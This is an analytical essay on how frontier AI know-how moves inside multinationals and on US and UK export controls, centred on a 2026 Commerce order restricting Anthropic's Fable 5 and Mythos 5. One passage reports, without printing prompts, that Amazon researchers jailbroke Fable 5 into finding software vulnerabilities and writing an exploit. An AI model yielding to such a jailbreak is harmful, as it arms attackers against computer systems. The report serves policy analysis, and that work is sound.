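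The other explanation is that he lost a power struggle. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, whose account Constantin sets against Google's, wrote that people close to DeepMind suspect a falling-out and think Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred him. Google has not addressed this. Only Hassabis and Pichai speak on the record in either account, and they have obvious reasons to describe a friendly handover, while the people Olson cites only suspect a quarrel. There is better evidence that the handover was gradual, because five of Cai's sources also said that Kavukcuoglu took over model development more than a year earlier. A gradual handover fits both explanations, since an executive can give up his duties willingly or under pressure.

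Google also disputes that power moved at all. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* reports that a dozen people familiar with the company described control returning to Silicon Valley. Three DeepMind engineers said much the same to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, and one called the change a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson replied that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Both sides could have their facts right, because many leaders remain in London but the one who decides about Gemini works in California and answers to Pichai.

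For the British government, the reason Hassabis left matters less than how Google made the change. Google altered who reports to whom and where they work without selling a company, so Britain had no clear moment to object, unlike with the 2014 sale. Yet the 2026 change may have done more to move decisions about frontier models out of Britain's reach.

The case is also some evidence that access to files was not enough to transfer the lab's knowledge. When Google merged the teams, it had owned the lab for nine years and could already open everything its staff had stored, yet it then brought key people to Mountain View. Much of this was probably meant to speed up decisions rather than to learn what the London staff knew, but people who move for that reason still bring their know-how with them.

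A parent company's need for these researchers could shrink. One of Cai's sources says Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has pushed the company to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, where AI improves itself without human help. If that works, the judgement of researchers in London would matter less to Google, and so would Britain's ability to regulate their workplace.

### Microsoft's lab in Beijing

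Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, and hired hundreds of researchers for it. According to Weise (2024), in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China*, they pioneered the company's work on speech, image and facial recognition and helped develop the kind of AI that later led to chatbots. Microsoft clearly gained knowledge from the lab, but much of that knowledge also reached people outside the company.

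*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, published in 2015 by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, is a good example. Neural networks process their input in layers, and networks with many layers had been hard to train. The four researchers made much deeper networks practical by having each layer add a correction to its input instead of producing a whole new output. Large language models still use this idea. Microsoft had it first, but the lab published it, so competitors could use it almost at once. By the end of 2016, He was at Facebook's AI lab in California and Sun was chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing start-up.

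China gained in other ways too. Wang Jian, who built up Alibaba's cloud business, had worked at the lab. In *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, 赵 calls the lab an essential training ground for the country's tech talent. More recently, GCN reports, a researcher named Cao left the lab for an AI institute at Tsinghua University under Zhang Yaqin, a former head of the lab. GCN links the move to American restrictions on research with China, but one person's career is weak evidence for that.

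In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move top researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, which could affect 20 to 40 people. The lab denied that it was leaving China, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023). Both can be true, since a company can move a few dozen people without closing a lab. Some researchers did move to Vancouver that year, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Shutters Shanghai Lab In Latest China Pullback* reports that in 2024 Microsoft offered relocation to 700 to 800 skilled staff in China, including AI employees.

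Microsoft Research Asia is still open, and its *About us* page lists staff in Beijing and Shanghai as well as Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Microsoft has been shrinking in China overall, but AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) describes the AI boom as a reason for it to stay. Infobae's *Microsoft reduce su presencia en China* (2026) cited sources in August 2026 who did not expect a complete withdrawal for the time being and thought the company's future there depended largely on AI.

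Microsoft could have copied every file in its Beijing lab to the United States without moving any staff. Its offers to relocate people suggest that it wanted to keep their skills and could not transfer them over the network. The offers also give China a different problem from the UK's. China still has the building and some of the researchers, but it cannot easily stop the parent company from inviting the best of them to work elsewhere.

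### People who leave

Researchers sometimes leave the foreign parent but stay in the host country. Arthur Mensch, who had worked for DeepMind in Paris, founded Mistral AI there in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked for Meta's AI lab in the city. American companies had therefore paid for much of the experience that made a French competitor possible.

In a newer example from London, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion and is valued at $5.1 billion. Founders tend to bring some of their friends with them, according to Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks researchers and engineers at ten AI companies.

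Zeki's figures, reported by Nolan, suggest that DeepMind has become much less able to attract and keep European talent. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Mistral and Anthropic had gained the most. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The lab is still growing despite the lower ratio. Zeki relies on public information and may undercount staff in these roles.

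Many of those who leave DeepMind go to other American companies. Over the 12 months to August 2026, 25% of departing DeepMind researchers and advanced engineers went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Similarly, Criscuolo found that in drugs and chemicals, knowledge from a company's foreign lab spread mainly to other multinationals in the company's home country. At DeepMind, the knowledge moves when people change jobs, so the parent can lose a researcher while its home country keeps the benefit. But the figures cover DeepMind staff everywhere, including those who were always in California, and someone who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic's London office still works in Britain.

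Employment contracts can slow these departures. Under a non-compete clause, an employee agrees not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. English courts enforce such a clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. French courts also require the employer to pay the employee for it. California voids almost all non-competes, and since 2024 its law has applied this rule wherever the contract was signed, though an English court need not accept that. In 2025 former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that some British staff had non-competes of up to a year, which in AI is long enough for a researcher's most current knowledge to become outdated.

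Non-compete clauses favour the parent in a way the host country may not intend. A Google researcher in London may have to wait a year to join a start-up across the street, but Google can send her to Mountain View next week. By enforcing the clause, British courts would slow the flow of knowledge to British companies but not to California. Parliament could limit non-competes by statute without the American government's cooperation.

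### Counting labs, and measuring what returns

In 2020 Roxanne Heston and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied where large American technology companies do AI research. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* found that the companies had AI labs all over the world, especially in North America, Europe and Asia, but that most of their AI staff were in the United States. These findings are out of date, since the study came before ChatGPT and most of the hiring that followed. Its distinction between labs and staff is still useful, because a company can open an office abroad with a handful of people.

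The number of labs can rise while a host country loses researchers. When Microsoft moved people from Beijing to Vancouver, a count of cities would have made the lab appear to be expanding. Zeki's newer data are better because they track 20,900 people, but hiring shares and departure ratios don't measure what those people know or whom they teach.

None of the studies of reverse knowledge transfer in the previous section covers a frontier AI lab. A researcher could adapt the Huawei method to such a lab by using the company's code repository instead of its patents. For each training method, the researcher would record when a team in London first used it, when a team in California first used it without London's help, and whether anyone had moved between the teams in between. If methods spread at the same rate with and without such moves, most of the knowledge would be passing through shared systems.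 If they spread much faster after someone moved, the knowledge would be mostly tacit, and a host country that kept its researchers would have kept something valuable.

It would be hard to prove cause from this, because managers send people to projects they already care about. The 2026 moves to Mountain View might help, since researchers could compare teams whose leaders left London with similar teams whose leaders stayed. Google has the records to do this, but outsiders can see only published papers and public job histories. The papers are also a biased sample, because DeepMind's embargo delays some of the most commercially valuable work.

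## Can export controls stop knowledge or models moving inside one company?

Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. A government can use them to try to keep a lab's files and know-how in the country. In June 2026 the US government used them to cut off foreigners, including the developer's foreign employees, from two AI models.

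American and British law both treat sending a file to a sister company abroad as an export, just like sending it to a customer. Belonging to the same group doesn't by itself remove the need for a licence, though there are a few exceptions, such as an American one for encryption products sent to US companies' foreign subsidiaries.

### How a transfer comes to need a licence

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They rest on a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, and the Commerce Department runs them through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For any transfer, a company must determine whether the regulations cover the item and that kind of transfer, whether they require a licence, and whether an exception applies.

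According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), American export regulations cover everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is now, and some foreign items that contain enough American content or were made directly with American technology. So a model that a London team trained comes under American export law as soon as a copy sits on a server in California, unless the company has published it.

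The regulations then name several kinds of movement. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. A re-export takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country. A deemed export happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS applies the same idea abroad, as a deemed re-export. For an American parent with a lab in London, the categories work like this:

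| What happens to the parent's source code | Category |
|---|---|
| A manager in California emails it to the London lab | Export to the UK |
| The London lab copies it to a server in Ireland | Re-export to Ireland |
| The London lab gives it to a contractor in Manchester | In-country transfer |
| An engineer in California shows it to a visiting British colleague | Deemed export to the UK |
| An engineer in London shows it to an Indian colleague | Deemed re-export to India |

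BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. Companies incorporated outside the United States are foreign persons, so DeepMind Technologies Limited is one, even though its ultimate parent is American.

Most of these movements need no licence, because most items are harmless. A licence requirement can come from the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items, or from rules about particular users and uses. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a given transfer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it wrote a public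 rule.

### Why a file, a service and a conversation differ

Sending a controlled file abroad is clearly an export. The harder cases, where no file moves and a foreign person only sees, uses or hears about something, depend on the meaning of "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a person releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or by sharing it with them in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad.

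The deemed export rule explicitly covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but exempts object code, the version that a computer runs. An American engineer can therefore give a foreign colleague in the same office a working program without a licence, but may need one to show her its source code. This distinction makes sense if the rule is meant to protect the ability to make things.

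Model weights don't fit neatly into export law's categories. Like object code, they run on a computer and people can't read them. But they are also the most expensive part of a model to make, and anyone who has them can adapt the model as well as run it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. Most lawyers who have written on the question seem to agree that weights are the easiest part of an AI system to bring under export law.

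Cloud access differs because users receive a program's answers but not the program. BIS addressed this in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins summarise. In 2009 it said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it. In 2011 it said that such a company needs no deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that letting people use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. The opinions answered particular companies' questions and were not meant as a full set of rules, but the cloud industry has relied on them ever since.

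A practical reason to treat access more lightly than a copy is that a company can end access in minutes but can't recall a copied file.

BIS also added a rule in 2016 that sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it from end to end, to a set standard, and does not deliberately store it in a country under an American arms embargo. The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the key. The rule helps with backups but would not help much with a model in use, because the computer that runs it has to decrypt the weights.

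Conversations between engineers can need a licence too. If an American engineer describes controlled technology to a London colleague on a video call, that counts as releasing it. But the call needs a licence only if BIS requires one for that technology. So far BIS has aimed its AI rules at chips, weights and particular models, and no list covers knowing how to rescue a failing training run.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

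The United States wrote a general rule for weights, but it never came into force in practice. BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies would need a licence to send closed (unpublished) model weights anywhere in the world if the training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule gave these weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091, in which E stands for technology.

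A licence exception relaxed this for allies. Companies in the United States and 18 other places, including the United Kingdom, could receive weights without a licence if their ultimate parent also had its headquarters in one of them. A London lab with a Californian parent would have qualified, but one with a parent in Beijing would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying that it stifled innovation. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as gone, while Crowell & Moring (2026) describe a decision not to enforce it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise calls the entry for weights unenforced. Either way, no American company needed a licence under that entry in June 2026, when the government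 wanted to control a model.

### The order of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

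On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models, including by deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason beyond the laws it cited.

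Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both affected models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

The government's supporters gave reasons that the letter did not. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls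 on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed minor vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it is easy to check, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. Anthropic described what this jailbreak had achieved, while officials seem to have worried about what the next one might allow in a model that could attack computer systems better than any other.

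Lutnick eased the order on 26 June in a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees, and for a list of more than 100 American partner companies and agencies and their foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5, the model that the public had used. Officials in allied countries complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

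On 30 June he withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented a customer suing over the order, lists Anthropic's promises in the withdrawal letter, which were to find and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

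### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the 12 June letter. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

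The first power is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, since a Canadian paralegal, for example, has no apparent link to Chinese military intelligence. The government could answer that a model can reach China through a third country. The 26 June letter mentioned "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Semafor reports American concern that Mythos had gone to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. But that is a reason to restrict some partners rather than all foreigners. Mayer Brown think the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis, given the model's abilities, but find no precedent for a licence requirement that applies regardless of country and use.

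Both powers also require something to have been exported, and Fable 5 stayed on its servers. Users typed questions and got answers, but never saw the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review argues that treating this as a release is a considerable stretch. When BIS revised the definition of a release in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one. Congress seems to have shared this understanding. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. In March the bill was in a Senate committee. Mayer Brown points out that the bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had this power.

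The government's best reply is that if a foreign lab can extract a model's abilities through the chat window, access amounts to release. A lab could do this by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chat access to object code. Skilled people can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations exempt object code from the deemed export rule. If that possibility does not make access to a program a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chat one.

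That answer is good but incomplete, because distillation is cheap enough that companies do it routinely, unlike most reverse engineering. A bigger problem is that the argument applies to someone who sends millions of questions. It could justify a limit on heavy users or a licence for rival labs, but not stopping a law firm's developer from asking for help with a bug.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another legal argument. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers might count, for example if they contained the information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon. The user plainly receives the answer, so there would be no doubt that it had been released. However, the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. On this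 theory, the blanket ban would also require a finding that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the export controls through the exception for published software. This objection seems weaker to me than the others, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy of it.

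No court has settled these questions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 Act and that no entry on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

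For a foreign-owned lab, the most important part of the order is the ban on foreign staff, which is also the most defensible part. The doubts about release concern customers, not employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would reach just those employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. So a narrower ban on foreign staff could well have survived even if a court had struck down the ban on foreign customers.

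### Who had to agree?

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies.

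At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

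Kessler's answer works for one of the two powers in the letter, the military intelligence power, because section 744.22(b) allows BIS to inform a company directly. It works less well for the other. The 2018 Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies by informing a company, but it applies this to technologies the government has identified, and it describes an interagency process with public comment for identifying them. If the letter needed that power to reach every foreigner in the world, skipping the process may have been a legal defect. If the military intelligence power was enough by itself, the letter had to stay within that power's short list of countries.

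Members of both parties were uneasy about regulation by private letter. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" it could use if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme the president had set up on 2 June. Under that scheme, developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The president's order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but companies may still feel pressure to take part after seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for 18 days.

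### What an American order does to the London lab

Suppose the London lab in the earlier example has just trained a model, and Commerce sends its Californian parent a letter worded like the one of 12 June. The London company and nearly all of its staff are foreign persons. An American citizen working there is not, but the letter would also cover any destination worldwide, so she would probably lose access too.

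If the weights are stored on the parent's servers in the United States, an engineer in California can lock the London team out of its own model within minutes. American officials would not have to go to Britain or ask the British government for anything. US export regulations cover any item located in the United States, even if British residents did the work.

The case is a little harder if the weights are on a server in a third country. A model made in the United States stays under American export law wherever it goes, so moving it to London would be a re-export. A model made entirely in Britain and stored in Norway, for example, would come under the regulations only if it contained enough American material or was made with certain American technology. The lab would have a real legal argument, but it might not persuade a parent company that faced criminal penalties in California and could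 replace the lab's directors.

The 26 June letter exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees". A multinational often employs its foreign researchers through other companies in the group, as Alphabet does in London, so an exemption in those words might leave out most of the people it was meant for. Any parent company with a London lab would want its lawyers to ask for the exemption to include "affiliates".

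The order would also affect the group's other work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that an internal tool may send requests to a restricted model without its users knowing. A London team could break the rules by using a coding assistant that someone in California had connected to a restricted model.

The London staff would keep their knowledge, though, including how they trained the model. The June letter restricted two models by name, but it did not stop an Anthropic researcher in San Francisco from telling a British colleague how to train a better one. Commerce could write a letter that also covered training methods, but it would then be trying to regulate daily video calls among several thousand colleagues, and it would cut the American parent off from the people it bought the lab for.

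### Could Britain stop weights or know-how leaving?

Britain has weaker legal powers over the same company, and in practice they are much weaker. The main laws are the Export Control Act 2002, a 2008 order made under it, and a regulation on dual-use items (civilian goods with military uses) that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Exports include sending listed software or technology abroad electronically, putting it on a shared system where people abroad can open it, and describing it to them over the telephone. A London lab that uploads listed technology to its parent's servers therefore needs a licence.

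British export controls are hard to apply here because of what they list and where the parent company is. In 2024 Britain added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to its controls, but not model weights. A general licence already covers exports of most listed dual-use items to the United States, because Britain regards it as a friendly destination. The British version of the "is informed" letter applies to items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Neither condition fits a transfer to Google's headquarters, so a minister would have no grounds for a letter like Lutnick's.

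The 2002 Act lets ministers control exports that might harm national security, so they could add the weights of frontier models to the control lists and exclude them from the general licence. This would give Britain a power it lacked in the earlier example, where it could stop the lab's work but not the release. The lab would have to get permission before sending weights to California, and its managers would risk prison if it did not.

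But the rule would cover only what leaves Britain, and DeepMind probably trains its models elsewhere. If a researcher in London starts a training run in an American data centre, the weights are created in America, so they are never exported from Britain. Britain would have to control the code and instructions the researcher sends. Every change she made to the shared code might then need a licence, and a lab that needed permission for each change would soon fall behind the frontier. An open licence with conditions would be more realistic, because it would let routine work continue while Britain kept some power to intervene.

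British law is also less strict about what people say and know than American law, under which speech anywhere can count as a release. Britain has no general deemed export rule, so a lab in London can show its technology to a visitor from head office without a licence. Explaining a listed technology in person to someone abroad is not normally an export either, unless it may help a weapons of mass destruction programme. The 2002 Act also protects the ordinary exchange of scientific research and information that is already public, and ministers can interfere with these only where necessary.

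### What no licence rule reaches

Licensing works when officials can describe the controlled thing well enough for a company to recognise it. Model weights trained with more than a set amount of computation are easy to describe, and so are two named models. Research taste is hard to describe, as is most of the tacit knowledge that moved between Huawei's engineers. Licences can hold back knowledge specific enough to list, as some of Huawei's foreign inventors found, but their seminars in China continued.

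Licence rules also do not stop people from moving. In principle, an engineer who learns controlled technology in one country and explains it in another may need a licence under American law, but no official will be present for the conversation. When Google brought Kavukcuoglu and others to Mountain View, it needed visas for them, not export licences, and the United States, which issues the visas, gained from the move.

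Export controls also do not cover published work, such as the Beijing lab's paper on residual networks. Reddie notes that open-weight models have escaped American control because nobody can contain a file once it is public. Tighter controls on closed weights may push some developers to publish their models, although few companies would give away a model that cost them billions just to avoid paperwork.

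The law is changing fastest on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS regulated remote access to chips in November 2026 by attaching conditions to the chips in a data centre, and these conditions depend on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. This lets BIS avoid classifying the access itself as an export.

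A parent company can also take over a lab's decisions without exporting anything. Google's reorganisation of August 2026 did not require any file to cross a border, so neither government had an export to license.

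## Why do some rules follow the parent's headquarters instead of the lab's address?

A multinational company can easily avoid a rule based only on where goods are going. If a Chinese company can't buy the best American AI chips for its lab in Beijing, it could open a subsidiary in Singapore, have the subsidiary buy the chips and train a model on them, and then copy the weights to Beijing. The subsidiary could also rent chips in a Malaysian data centre or pay an American developer for access to a finished model. The United States now has rules against the first two routes, and those rules depend on who owns the customer. It has no clear rule against the third.

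### Buying chips

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or "Country Group D:5". Group D:5 is the American list of countries under an arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, but China is the one with frontier AI labs. In the original rule, BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

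The test is based on headquarters and ignores the place of incorporation, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese even though the group's ultimate parent is a Cayman Islands company. Neither company would be Chinese under the traditional approach in *Barcelona Traction*.

For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 had moved the part about the more powerful chips into its own worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS announced that May it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied because it was older than the scheme. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the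 ultimate owners of all their customers and to consider reporting any past violations.

Nobody has published a figure for how many chips reached Chinese-owned companies abroad in the meantime, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips going to China itself, but kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The Singapore subsidiary may therefore have a worse chance of a licence for those chips than its parent in Beijing. Preventing evasion can't fully explain this, since a parent that may get the chips directly has less reason to evade the rules.

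### Companies that a listed company owns

Other restrictions apply to particular companies. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them some or all American goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary that would not be restricted by the listing until BIS found it and published another rule.

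BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that one or more of them own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. It did the same for companies owned by those on BIS's list of military end users and by some sanctioned parties. BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, which many exporters already had to follow.

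The Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a business. In one of BIS's examples, listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted too. C owns 50% of company D, and because C is now restricted, its whole stake in D counts and D is also covered. C could be a holding company in Singapore and D an AI lab in Malaysia.

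If you multiply the stakes along the chain instead, A and B together own only 25% of the lab (50% of 50%). C and D also inherit the harshest terms that apply to any of their listed owners. Exporters need a licence to send A anything covered by American export law, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. B's terms are milder, but C and D get A's terms, and would even if A held 15% and B held 35%.

The method can also miss a much larger stake. The law firm Davis Polk gives an example under the Treasury's version of the test, and expects BIS to count the same way. A listed company owns 49% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a third company. The listed company owns the other 40% of the third company directly, so its total stake is 0.49 × 60% + 40%, or about 69%. But because 49% is just under the threshold, the test counts only the direct 40%.

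| Listed companies' stakes | Stake in the lab by multiplication | Stake the rule counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% + 15% of a holding company that owns 50% of the lab | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| 49% of a holding company that owns 60% of the lab, plus 40% of the lab directly | 69% | 40% | No |
| 50% of the same holding company, plus 40% of the lab directly | 70% | 100% | Yes |

A sharp threshold lets exporters determine whether a customer is above it, if they know the shareholdings. But a listed company can also work out exactly how much of its stake to sell to get below the threshold. BIS can still list a company below 50% by name, and it asked for comments on whether that figure was too high.

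Control without ownership does not trigger the rule. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, BIS treats a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that the exporter must investigate. A listed company with a position in a lab like Microsoft's in OpenAI would not bring that lab under the rule.

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended new export controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Until then the old test applies, and the listing of a company does not cover its separate subsidiary unless BIS names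 the subsidiary too.

### Renting chips

Neither of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so data centres abroad could sell remote access to customers who could not have bought the chips. The law firm Wiley Rein finds in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November 2026 rule narrows this exemption considerably but does not abolish it.

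BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a supplier to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies that already need a licence to buy chips. Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Group D:5. BIS will decide applications case by case. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) announced.

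Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work together as one. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer and faster.

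At full speed, 760 H100s would take over four years to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the abandoned 2025 rule would have controlled model weights. So the new rule covers even customers who rent far too little compute to train a frontier model in a useful time. A low threshold makes sense if the worry is that a lab will split its work between data centres. A lab could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

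The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents a significant amount to a Chinese-owned lab, the operator needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

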